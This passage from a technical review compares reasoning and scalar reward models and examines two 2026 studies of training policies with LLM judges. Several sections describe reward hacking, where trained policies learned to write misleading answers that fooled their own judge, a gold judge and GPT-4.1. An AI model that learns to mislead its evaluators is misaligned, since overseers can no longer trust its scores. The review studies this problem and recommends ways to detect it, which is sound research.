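| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 5.6 | 4.5 | 10.1 |

JudgeLRM's lead over the supervised model grows with a domain's need for reasoning, and a straight line fits the five domains closely ($R^2=0.95$). But a fit this close is partly luck, because there are only five domains and each has only 104 to 195 comparisons. With samples that small, each F1 score could easily be off by 4 points, about as much as the gains differ from one another.

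The trend also depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the untrained base model, but their figure uses the supervised model. The line slopes downwards when the comparison is with the base model, because supervised training had gained so much in domains that needed little reasoning. The data therefore support a narrower claim that reinforcement learning helped where supervised training had helped least.

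The ratings of reasoning demand are also unreliable. In one example, the two proposed answers to the equation $x^3-4x^2+6x-24=0$ are $x=2$ and $x=0$. The rating model gave this comparison 3 out of 10 for reasoning. Its explanation was that the answers were simple to check, and it marked $x=2$ as correct. Both answers are wrong, since substituting 2 gives −20 and substituting 0 gives −24. The model gave a higher rating, 7, to a comparison of two sets of notes on American history.

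### Model size and token budget

RM-R1 became more accurate with size. Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, its scores in percent were:

| Starting model | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 73.9 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Reasoning model | 69.2 | 79.6 | 81.5 |

Chen and colleagues also report that larger instruction-tuned models had greater relative improvement from training. They fitted a straight line to the results at the three sizes and extended it to 3 and 72 billion parameters. Three points are too few to establish a scaling law, particularly one that predicts results at more than twice the largest size tested.

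Whitehouse and colleagues' J1 results allow a check with another family of models. The table compares each trained judge with its untrained Llama model. "Errors removed" is the gain divided by the untrained model's error rate.

| Test | Gain, 8B | Gain, 70B | Errors removed, 8B | Errors removed, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 3.9 | 0.4 | 9% | 1% |
| PPE, checked labels | 4.5 | 7.2 | 10% | 21% |
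| RewardBench | 16.2 | 7.9 | 53% | 54% |
| RM-Bench | 19.4 | 13.2 | 42% | 43% |
| JudgeBench | 9.7 | 11.4 | 14% | 22% |
| FollowBenchEval | 18.1 | 17.1 | 26% | 36% |

The smaller model gained more percentage points on four of the six tests, but it also had more errors to correct. The larger model eliminated at least as large a share of its errors as the smaller one on every test except human preferences. Larger models therefore seem to benefit more from this training, though the choice of measure can hide or exaggerate the effect.

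Chen and colleagues say scalar models don't benefit from size the way RM-R1 does, but their evidence is thin. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model averaged only 0.3 points more than the 20-billion one. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model beat its 27-billion one by 3.7 points, though the two came from different model families.

Chen and colleagues attribute the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1's higher accuracy under larger token limits to longer reasoning. But a model that usually reasons at length can run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict, so part of the rise may come from letting it finish. J1's pairwise judgments settled at around 500 tokens, so a good judge doesn't always need thousands of tokens.

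Liu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about long reasoning. On 300 RewardBench items, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge that had received only warm-start training. But 300 items is a small sample. On the full benchmark, Whitehouse and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at 90.6%, above DeepSeek-GRM's 86.0%. Differences in prompting could explain much of the disagreement.

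### The standings in 2026

In May 2025, reasoning judges seemed to have overtaken scalar reward models. The best RM-R1 model averaged 81.5% on the three benchmarks used to evaluate it, while the best scalar model in the comparison, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, averaged 78.8%. INF-ORM led on RewardBench, 95.1% to 90.9%, but RM-R1 was 13 percentage points ahead on RM-Bench.

Scalar models have since caught up and, on several tests, moved ahead. The following scores come from a comparison in *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026). RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench in which most questions require choosing the best of four responses.

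| Model | Judge training | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen team's judge, 30B | Reinforcement learning on verdicts and reasons | – | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | Reinforcement learning | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
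| TIR-Judge-Zero, 8B | Reinforcement learning, with a Python tool | 73.4 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B, from a reasoning model | Reinforcement learning | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | None | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skill-RM, Qwen3.5 27B | None | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

Skill-RM gives an untrained Qwen3.5 model a folder of criteria, checklists and tools, which the model consults as it needs them.

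An 8-billion-parameter scalar model scores higher on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench than every judge trained by reinforcement learning. The Qwen team's judge leads it by 2 points on JudgeBench, a difference of only seven pairs. A Qwen3.5 model with no judge training also beats most of the trained judges, and it beats RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model on all three tests.

The same pattern holds on PPE. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 70.6% on human preferences and 75.1% on checked labels. The 70-billion-parameter J1 had scored 66.3% and 72.9%.

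These standings don't show that scalar training is the better method. The Skywork-Reward-V2 paper is about curating preference data on a large scale, and none of these comparisons includes a reasoning judge trained on the same data. RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model also start from models a generation older than Qwen3.5. The table omits the later 32-billion-parameter J1, and the only proprietary models in the comparison, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

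IF-RewardBench, a newer test, is harder for both kinds of model. Judges rank responses by how well they follow instructions, and the rankings are scored by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the truth. Chen and colleagues list scores of 0.05 for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, 0.07 for the Reward Reasoning Model and 0.13 for the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, while the untrained Qwen3.5 model scored 0.41. High scores on the established benchmarks evidently don't guarantee that a judge can check whether responses follow detailed instructions.

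### Checking a claimed gain

A reader can test most claims of improvement with a few checks.

- Compare the base models. The two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 are the same size, but the Llama one averages 7.5 points more over the three tests in the table above. That is twice RM-R1's gain over training on labels.
- Compare the data, including anything a stronger model contributed. RM-R1 and its labels-only baseline saw the same pairs, but only RM-R1 saw reasoning by Claude and o3.
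- Find out how the test handles order. On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter EvalPlanner was right 38.2% of the time in one order and 62.8% in the other. The 70-billion-parameter J1 averaged 70.8% in a single order but was right in both orders only 60.0% of the time. A scalar model scores each response separately, so swapping them costs it nothing.
- Count the samples. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Rubric-RM, a supervised 8-billion-parameter judge, scored 65.0% with one vote and 68.1% with five. RM-R1's 66.4% falls between the two.
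- Make sure that every model took the same test. Wang and colleagues report an average of 66.2% for their diffusion reward model, which produces a spread of possible scores, and 65.6% for DeepSeek-GRM. But the diffusion model's RMB score appears to cover only two-way comparisons, while DeepSeek-GRM's also covers the harder task of finding the best of several responses. If both scores covered the whole of RMB, the diffusion model's average would drop to about 65% and its lead would disappear.
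- Look for missing competitors. Chen and colleagues' comparison for RightDiff leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose Llama version, at the same size, scored 16.7 points higher on RM-Bench.
- Check the size of the test set against the size of the gain.

For the last check, let $n$ be the number of pairs and $d$ the share of pairs that exactly one of the two judges gets right. When the judges are close in accuracy, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly

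$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

A lead at least about twice this large is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of pairs. Papers seldom report $d$, but 20% is a reasonable guess for two decent judges.

| Test | Pairs | Lead needed if $d$ is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| FollowBenchEval | 205 | 6.2 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 4.8 points |
| PandaLM | 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 1.6 points |
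| PPE, checked labels | 12,700 | 0.8 points |

By this standard, J1's 11.8-point lead over EvalPlanner on JudgeBench at 8 billion parameters is convincing, but its 3.4-point lead at 70 billion is not.

The number of pairs can also overstate how much evidence a benchmark contains. RM-Bench's roughly 4,000 samples come from 1,327 prompts, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) breaks down into 529 for maths, 441 for safety, 228 for code and 129 for chat. The four domains count equally towards the overall score, so each chat prompt has about four times the weight of a maths prompt. If a judge goes from wrong to right on every sample from five chat prompts, its overall score rises by about one point.

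## Using the judge to train another model

Benchmarks test a judge on a fixed set of responses. When a judge supplies rewards, training keeps changing the policy's responses to earn higher rewards, so the judge soon has to assess text unlike its training data. If the judge overrates some feature, the policy can learn to produce that feature and earn higher rewards without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

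A judge with higher static accuracy can therefore be worse for training another model. Suppose one judge is right on 90% of pairs and makes its errors at random. Another is right on 95%, and all its errors come from always preferring an answer that opens with a quotation. Random errors make a policy trained with the first judge learn a little slowly, but a policy trained with the second learns to open every answer with a quotation.

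Raychev and colleagues make a related point about DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's log-probability margin for the truly better response over the worse one, relative to a frozen reference model. A right verdict gives the loss $\ell_+=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and a wrong one gives $\ell_-=-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Their gradients differ by

$$\nabla\ell_- - \nabla\ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

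The damage from an error depends on $\nabla\Delta$, which varies from pair to pair, so two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they err on different pairs.

Two controlled studies from 2026 tested how well a judge's static accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. Their results seem at first to conflict on whether reasoning judges produce better policies.

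### Policies trained on a stronger model's standards

In the Meta and Yale study, Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b both to label the judges' training data and to score the finished policies. They compared the warm-started and RL-only reasoning judges with label-only judges, which had learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's scores without reasoning.

Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, on about 117,000 new prompts for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. A full run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran the judge. That is several times the compute used to train the judge.

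Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own judge, but their scores from the gold judge differed. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, as before.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| Label-only, 14B, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
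| RL-only reasoning, 4B | 85.1 | Failed in a similar way |
| RL-only reasoning, 8B | 86.0 | Failed in a similar way |
| Warm-started reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Warm-started reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on fixed responses predicted these outcomes poorly. The label-only judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained with it failed. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but only policies trained with the warm-started one kept improving under the gold judge.

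Larger label-only judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented the decline. A KL penalty on the policy didn't prevent it either, at any of four strengths between 0.001 and 0.1. A warm-started judge with only 1.7 billion parameters was also too weak to prevent it, though its policies declined less severely than those of a label-only judge of the same size.

The length of the copied reasoning also mattered. Of the policies trained with three 8-billion-parameter judges that had copied brief, medium or long reasoning, those trained with the brief-reasoning judge had the worst reward hacking. Policies trained with the medium-reasoning judge were better, especially those that started from Qwen2.5, but on average they were worse than those trained with the long-reasoning judge. The medium-reasoning judge had the same agreement as the RL-only judge of its size, which again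 suggests that copying the gold judge's reasoning had an effect that agreement doesn't measure.

An untrained Qwen3 reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters produced only small gains under the gold judge. Reasoning alone was evidently not enough.

### High scores without good answers

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the high-scoring policies had learned to mislead judges instead of answering well.

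The policies learned to fool every judge in the table, but the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, detected this only in some cases. The label-only judges probably had weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share. The warm-started judges had learned to reason like the gold judge, so whatever fooled them was more likely to fool it too. The scores of the policies trained with warm-started judges rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy. Some of the slower rise may have been real improvement, but we can't tell how much from the gold judge's scores.

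The judges' prompt already contained a warning about responses written to manipulate the score. Several further revisions aimed at the specific problem didn't help the gold judge detect it.

The same policy also did well with a different judge on different prompts. In the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark, a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares a policy's answers with a baseline model's. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policies that started from Qwen models did less well.

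Switching to pairwise verdicts didn't solve the problem, and the results followed the same pattern as with pointwise judges. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the reasoning judge matched 94.8% of the gold judge's verdicts and the label-only judge 90.0%. A response's reward was the share of the other seven responses to the same prompt that it beat, and training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge. The Llama policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, close to o3's 86.8%. Those prompts include open-ended software engineering and maths problems, so a developer should be suspicious of such a high score from a small Llama model even before reading its answers.

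### Policies trained to write stories

Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on votes for 21,000 pairs of Reddit short stories. This gold judge, which gives its verdict without reasoning, agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 other pairs, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the new labels. They trained the label-only judges by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by GRPO with no warm start.

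Raychev and colleagues trained the policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts and learned from the judge's verdicts. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared stories from the saved versions of the policies, and the team fitted Elo ratings to the results. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected win rate of 64%.

The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size. The label-only judges nevertheless trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings.

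| Policy | Judge | Lead of the policy trained with the label-only judge, in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 67%. Five of the intervals are entirely above zero, but they account only for random variation in the gold judge's comparisons. Each setting had only one training run, and a second could give a different result.

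In a separate set of ratings for 4-billion-parameter policies and judges, the policy trained with the label-only judge peaked at 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 at step 320, then fell to 501 at step 460, while its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. This divergence is the usual sign of reward hacking. Across all eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained with label-only judges lost 60.

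Single ratings are noisy, however. In the same comparison, the rating of a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542 in the last ten shared steps. That jump is as large as the average lead in the table, so some of the peaks may be lucky. Label-only judges still led in seven settings when each policy's five best ratings were averaged, by 107 points on average, so lucky peaks don't explain the whole result.

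### Which judges taught best

More training could make a judge more accurate but worse for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues trained a policy with each saved version of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The version from step 250, which had a static accuracy of 79.2%, produced a better policy than the version from step 300, which had 82.3%.

Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best label-only judge was the largest, at 14 billion. Among the reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one (peaks of 1,507 and 1,451). Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula in which doubling a label-only judge's size adds 136 Elo points, and doubling the policy's size adds 176. The formula fits the data well, but its six coefficients were fitted to only 16 runs.

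Larger policies also peaked sooner when trained with a reasoning judge. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though the experiment didn't test this.

Keeping the policy close to its starting point didn't help here either. In DPO, a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from that starting point. With a label-only judge, the smallest value tested, 0.002, gave the highest gold rating, 1,122, while 0.1 gave less than 400. Those runs lasted only about 260 steps, so the result partly reflects how fast the policies could learn, and longer runs might have exposed more hacking.

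A policy with a high gold rating could still write repetitively. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best label-only policy began with the same line.

Raychev and colleagues also had a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compare the best policies in two settings. It preferred the stories from the label-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which they call inconclusive. But in both settings the label-only side won less often than expected from the gold judge's ratings. With 4-billion-parameter judges it won 17 of 40 comparisons (43%), compared with an expected rate of about 69%. With 14-billion ones it won 25 of 40 (63%), compared with about 82%. Both expected rates lie outside the 95% intervals for the observed ones. Some shrinkage is natural, because the version of each policy was chosen using the gold judge's own ratings, but much of the advantage may be specific to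 that judge.

### Where the studies agree

The two designs differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons | Fine-tuned Qwen3, which gives only a verdict |
| Source of its standards | General training and a prompt | Reddit votes |
| Reasoning judges | Copied the gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO; or GRPO alone | GRPO alone |
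| Judge's output | Mostly single scores | Verdicts on pairs |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Best policies, according to the gold judge | From warm-started reasoning judges | Usually from label-only judges |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues used only RL to train their reasoning judges, and RL-only judges also failed in the Meta and Yale study. Neither study supports the idea that a judge trained by GRPO alone, despite its good static accuracy, is better than a label-only judge for training another model.

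In both studies, the most successful judges worked in the same way as the gold judge. One gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasons, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did best. The other, the story judge, gives only a verdict, and the judges that did the same usually did best. This similarity may explain much of both results, because a policy loses less under the gold judge when the judge that trained it misses the same flaws. Raychev and colleagues suggest a version of this explanation, that their gold judge and label-only judges may both revert to the original Qwen models' preferences when judging unfamiliar stories.

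The results do conflict for label-only judges. Policies trained with them collapsed in one study and mostly held up in the other. Raychev and colleagues' runs were shorter, so their policies might have collapsed with more training. The difference could also come from the task, the policy's training algorithm or the move from scores to pairs.

The Meta and Yale study separates the effect of copied reasoning from that of GRPO, since it includes judges with and without the warm start. It can't show that a policy improved in quality, because its gold judge was fooled. The story study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method, because every label-only judge used supervised fine-tuning and every reasoning judge used GRPO. It does show that static accuracy can rank two practical recipes in the wrong order, at least according to its gold judge. People didn't rate the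 policies' writing in either study, so neither shows which judge trains the policy that people would prefer.

### Results with other judges

A judge's accuracy on static benchmarks and the quality of the policy trained with it sometimes rise together, as they did with two judges from the Qwen team. The judge trained with a reward for its reasons beat the verdict-only judge on static benchmarks. Wang and colleagues then used each judge to train the same 30-billion-parameter policy and tested the resulting policies on Arena-Hard v2.

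| Policy | Difficult prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Judge rewarded for its verdict | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Judge rewarded for its verdict and reasons | 21.2 | 69.1 |

The seven-point gain in creative writing is well outside the margin of error, while the confidence intervals for the difficult prompts overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests contain hidden constraints, such as required elements and word limits, that only a careful judge checks. But the Llama policy scored 89.6% on this same benchmark with misleading answers, so a high score is convincing only alongside evidence that the answers didn't mislead GPT-4.1 or its counterpart.

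Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either RM-R1 or Rubric-ARM as the judge. The judge compared each sampled response with the policy's own most likely response, once in each order, and the sampled response earned half a point for each win. IFEval is a safer test of the trained model than AlpacaEval because a program checks whether responses follow instructions such as word limits, while AlpacaEval relies on a language model to pick the winner.

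| Judge used in training | IFEval, strict | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| RM-R1 | 73.6 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| Rubric-ARM | 76.2 | 56.2 | 44.8 |

RM-R1 raised the AlpacaEval score by 19.7 points, but by only 6.5 after adjusting for length, so much of the gain came with longer answers. It raised the IFEval score by 1.1 points. Rubric-ARM did better on all three measures, including IFEval, which doesn't use a judge.

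Xu and colleagues also used several reward models to label pairs for DPO. The policy's average over four IFEval measures was 77.3 before DPO, 76.0 with labels from a scalar Skywork model, 79.5 with the supervised judge Rubric-RM and 80.4 with Rubric-ARM, which was trained by reinforcement learning. The policy's averages over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval were 41.0, 47.9, 48.6 and 51.7, in the same order. Rubric-ARM was more accurate than Rubric-RM on static tests, and its labels also produced a better policy, although the IFEval gain over Rubric-RM was small, at 0.9 points.

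### Turning verdicts into rewards

How a developer converts a judge's output into a reward can matter as much as the choice of judge. *RRC* (short for ranking-based reward construction) examines a common method in which the judge compares each response with a reference, and the reward is the probability that the judge's final verdict favors the response.

The judge's probability that a response beats the reference works badly as a reward after a long reasoning trace. The reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the judge writes it, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. A response that barely beats the reference and an excellent one may both get 0.99. GRPO then treats them almost alike or, if every response in the group wins, enlarges a meaningless difference between them.

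*RRC* replaces the probability with a count of wins. A response can compete with the other responses in its group, or with a fixed set of answers written by an earlier model, called anchors. If there are $n$ anchors $a_1,\dots,a_n$, response $o_i$ earns

$$r(o_i)=\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[o_i\succ a_k]$$

where each term is 1 if the judge prefers the response to that anchor. The scale $\alpha$ has no effect under GRPO. An excellent response can now beat eight anchors and a slightly better one five.

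The table shows how well an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy performed after training with different rewards. The scalar model and the judge were the same size and were trained on the same 40,500 preference pairs, although the judge also learned from the annotators' written explanations. The problems in MATH-500 have known answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
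| None | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Judge, verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Judge, wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Judge, wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

The judge was hardly better than the scalar model when rewards came from its verdict probabilities, and slightly worse in maths. Counting wins instead gave it a clear lead on all three tests, and the maths result can't come from answers that merely appeal to a judge. These judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning, but verdict probabilities should cause the same problem for a judge trained by GRPO, since the correctness reward also pushes it towards near-certain verdicts.

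Anchors reduce the number of comparisons only when there are fewer than about half as many anchors as responses, although the paper presents them as the option that needs less computation. Comparing every pair of eight responses once takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each response with eight anchors takes 64. With eight votes per comparison, those 64 comparisons require the judge to run 512 times for a single prompt.

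A better way of turning verdicts into rewards doesn't make the judge harder to fool. In the Meta and Yale study, the policies trained with a pairwise judge were also rewarded when their responses beat others in the same group, and they still learned to mislead the judge.

### Judges in published training recipes

Developers of larger models often combine the judge's score with other rules. For tasks without checkable answers, StepFun has a reasoning judge compare each response with a fixed reference, so a group of eight responses needs only eight comparisons. The judge outputs its confidence that the response beats the reference, and a program converts this into a Bradley-Terry win rate. The judge's score includes a penalty to discourage long responses. Responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or mixed languages receive zero reward regardless of the judge's score.

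*Each Prompt Matters*, from Shopee, uses a simpler all-or-nothing reward, which the policy earns only if its response matches or beats a reference. Once the policy reliably matches the reference, further improvement earns no extra reward.

*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) divides the work differently. A scalar reward model scores creative writing and general questions, and a reasoning judge checks science and maths answers, where it can recognise different ways of writing the same correct expression. This fits the static results, in which reasoning helped most on problems that the judge could solve. The paper also compares the reasoning judge with a rule-based checker and with a judge that gives its verdict without reasoning, but it does so on a human-labelled test set, which measures static accuracy and not how good a policy each would train.

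In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe a model for English and eight Indian languages that they built at the company Gnani.AI. In an experiment outside the released model, they trained a policy against a 26-billion-parameter judge that had beaten a 235-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench. As a side effect, the policy lost some of its other capabilities. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, then restored 81% of what the policy had lost and kept most of the gains.

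The released model is a starker example of what a reward can leave out, although its rewards came from checkable tasks rather than a judge. The tasks didn't require the model to answer in the user's language, and after training it answered 91.7% of a set of Indian-language reading questions in English, up from 8.7%.

### Checking a policy during training

A developer should keep at least one evaluator out of training. It should come from a different model family than the judge and the source of its labels, and should not share their reasoning traces. If the policy's score from its own judge keeps rising while the outside score stalls or falls, the developer should stop training and go back to an earlier version of the policy. The comparison needs enough prompts, since a win rate from 80 comparisons has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 takes about 400.

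As an outside evaluator in the Meta and Yale study, GPT-4.1 gave the misleading policies high scores. So somebody also has to read the outputs, particularly after a sudden rise in reward. This needn't take long. If a policy uses a trick in a fifth of its answers, 20 randomly chosen answers have a 99% chance of including at least one example. If it uses the trick in one answer out of 20, the reader needs 59 answers for a 95% chance.

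Tests that a program can mark should run alongside the judge's scores, even if the policy is learning to write stories. They can reveal that the policy has lost skills, started ignoring instructions or switched language. The average length of answers and the share that begin with the same line are also easy to track.

Static accuracy can still rule out weak judges, but the final choice should depend on how well the policies trained with them perform. A developer can save the judge every 50 steps, train a small policy with each of the last few versions, and use the outside evaluator to compare the policies. Short trials can miss hacking that appears late, as it did after 700 steps or more in the Meta and Yale study, so the chosen judge still needs monitoring through the full run. If the same outside evaluator is used to pick the judge, the settings and the stopping point, those choices will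 gradually overfit to its preferences. The last comparison should therefore use fresh prompts and human raters.
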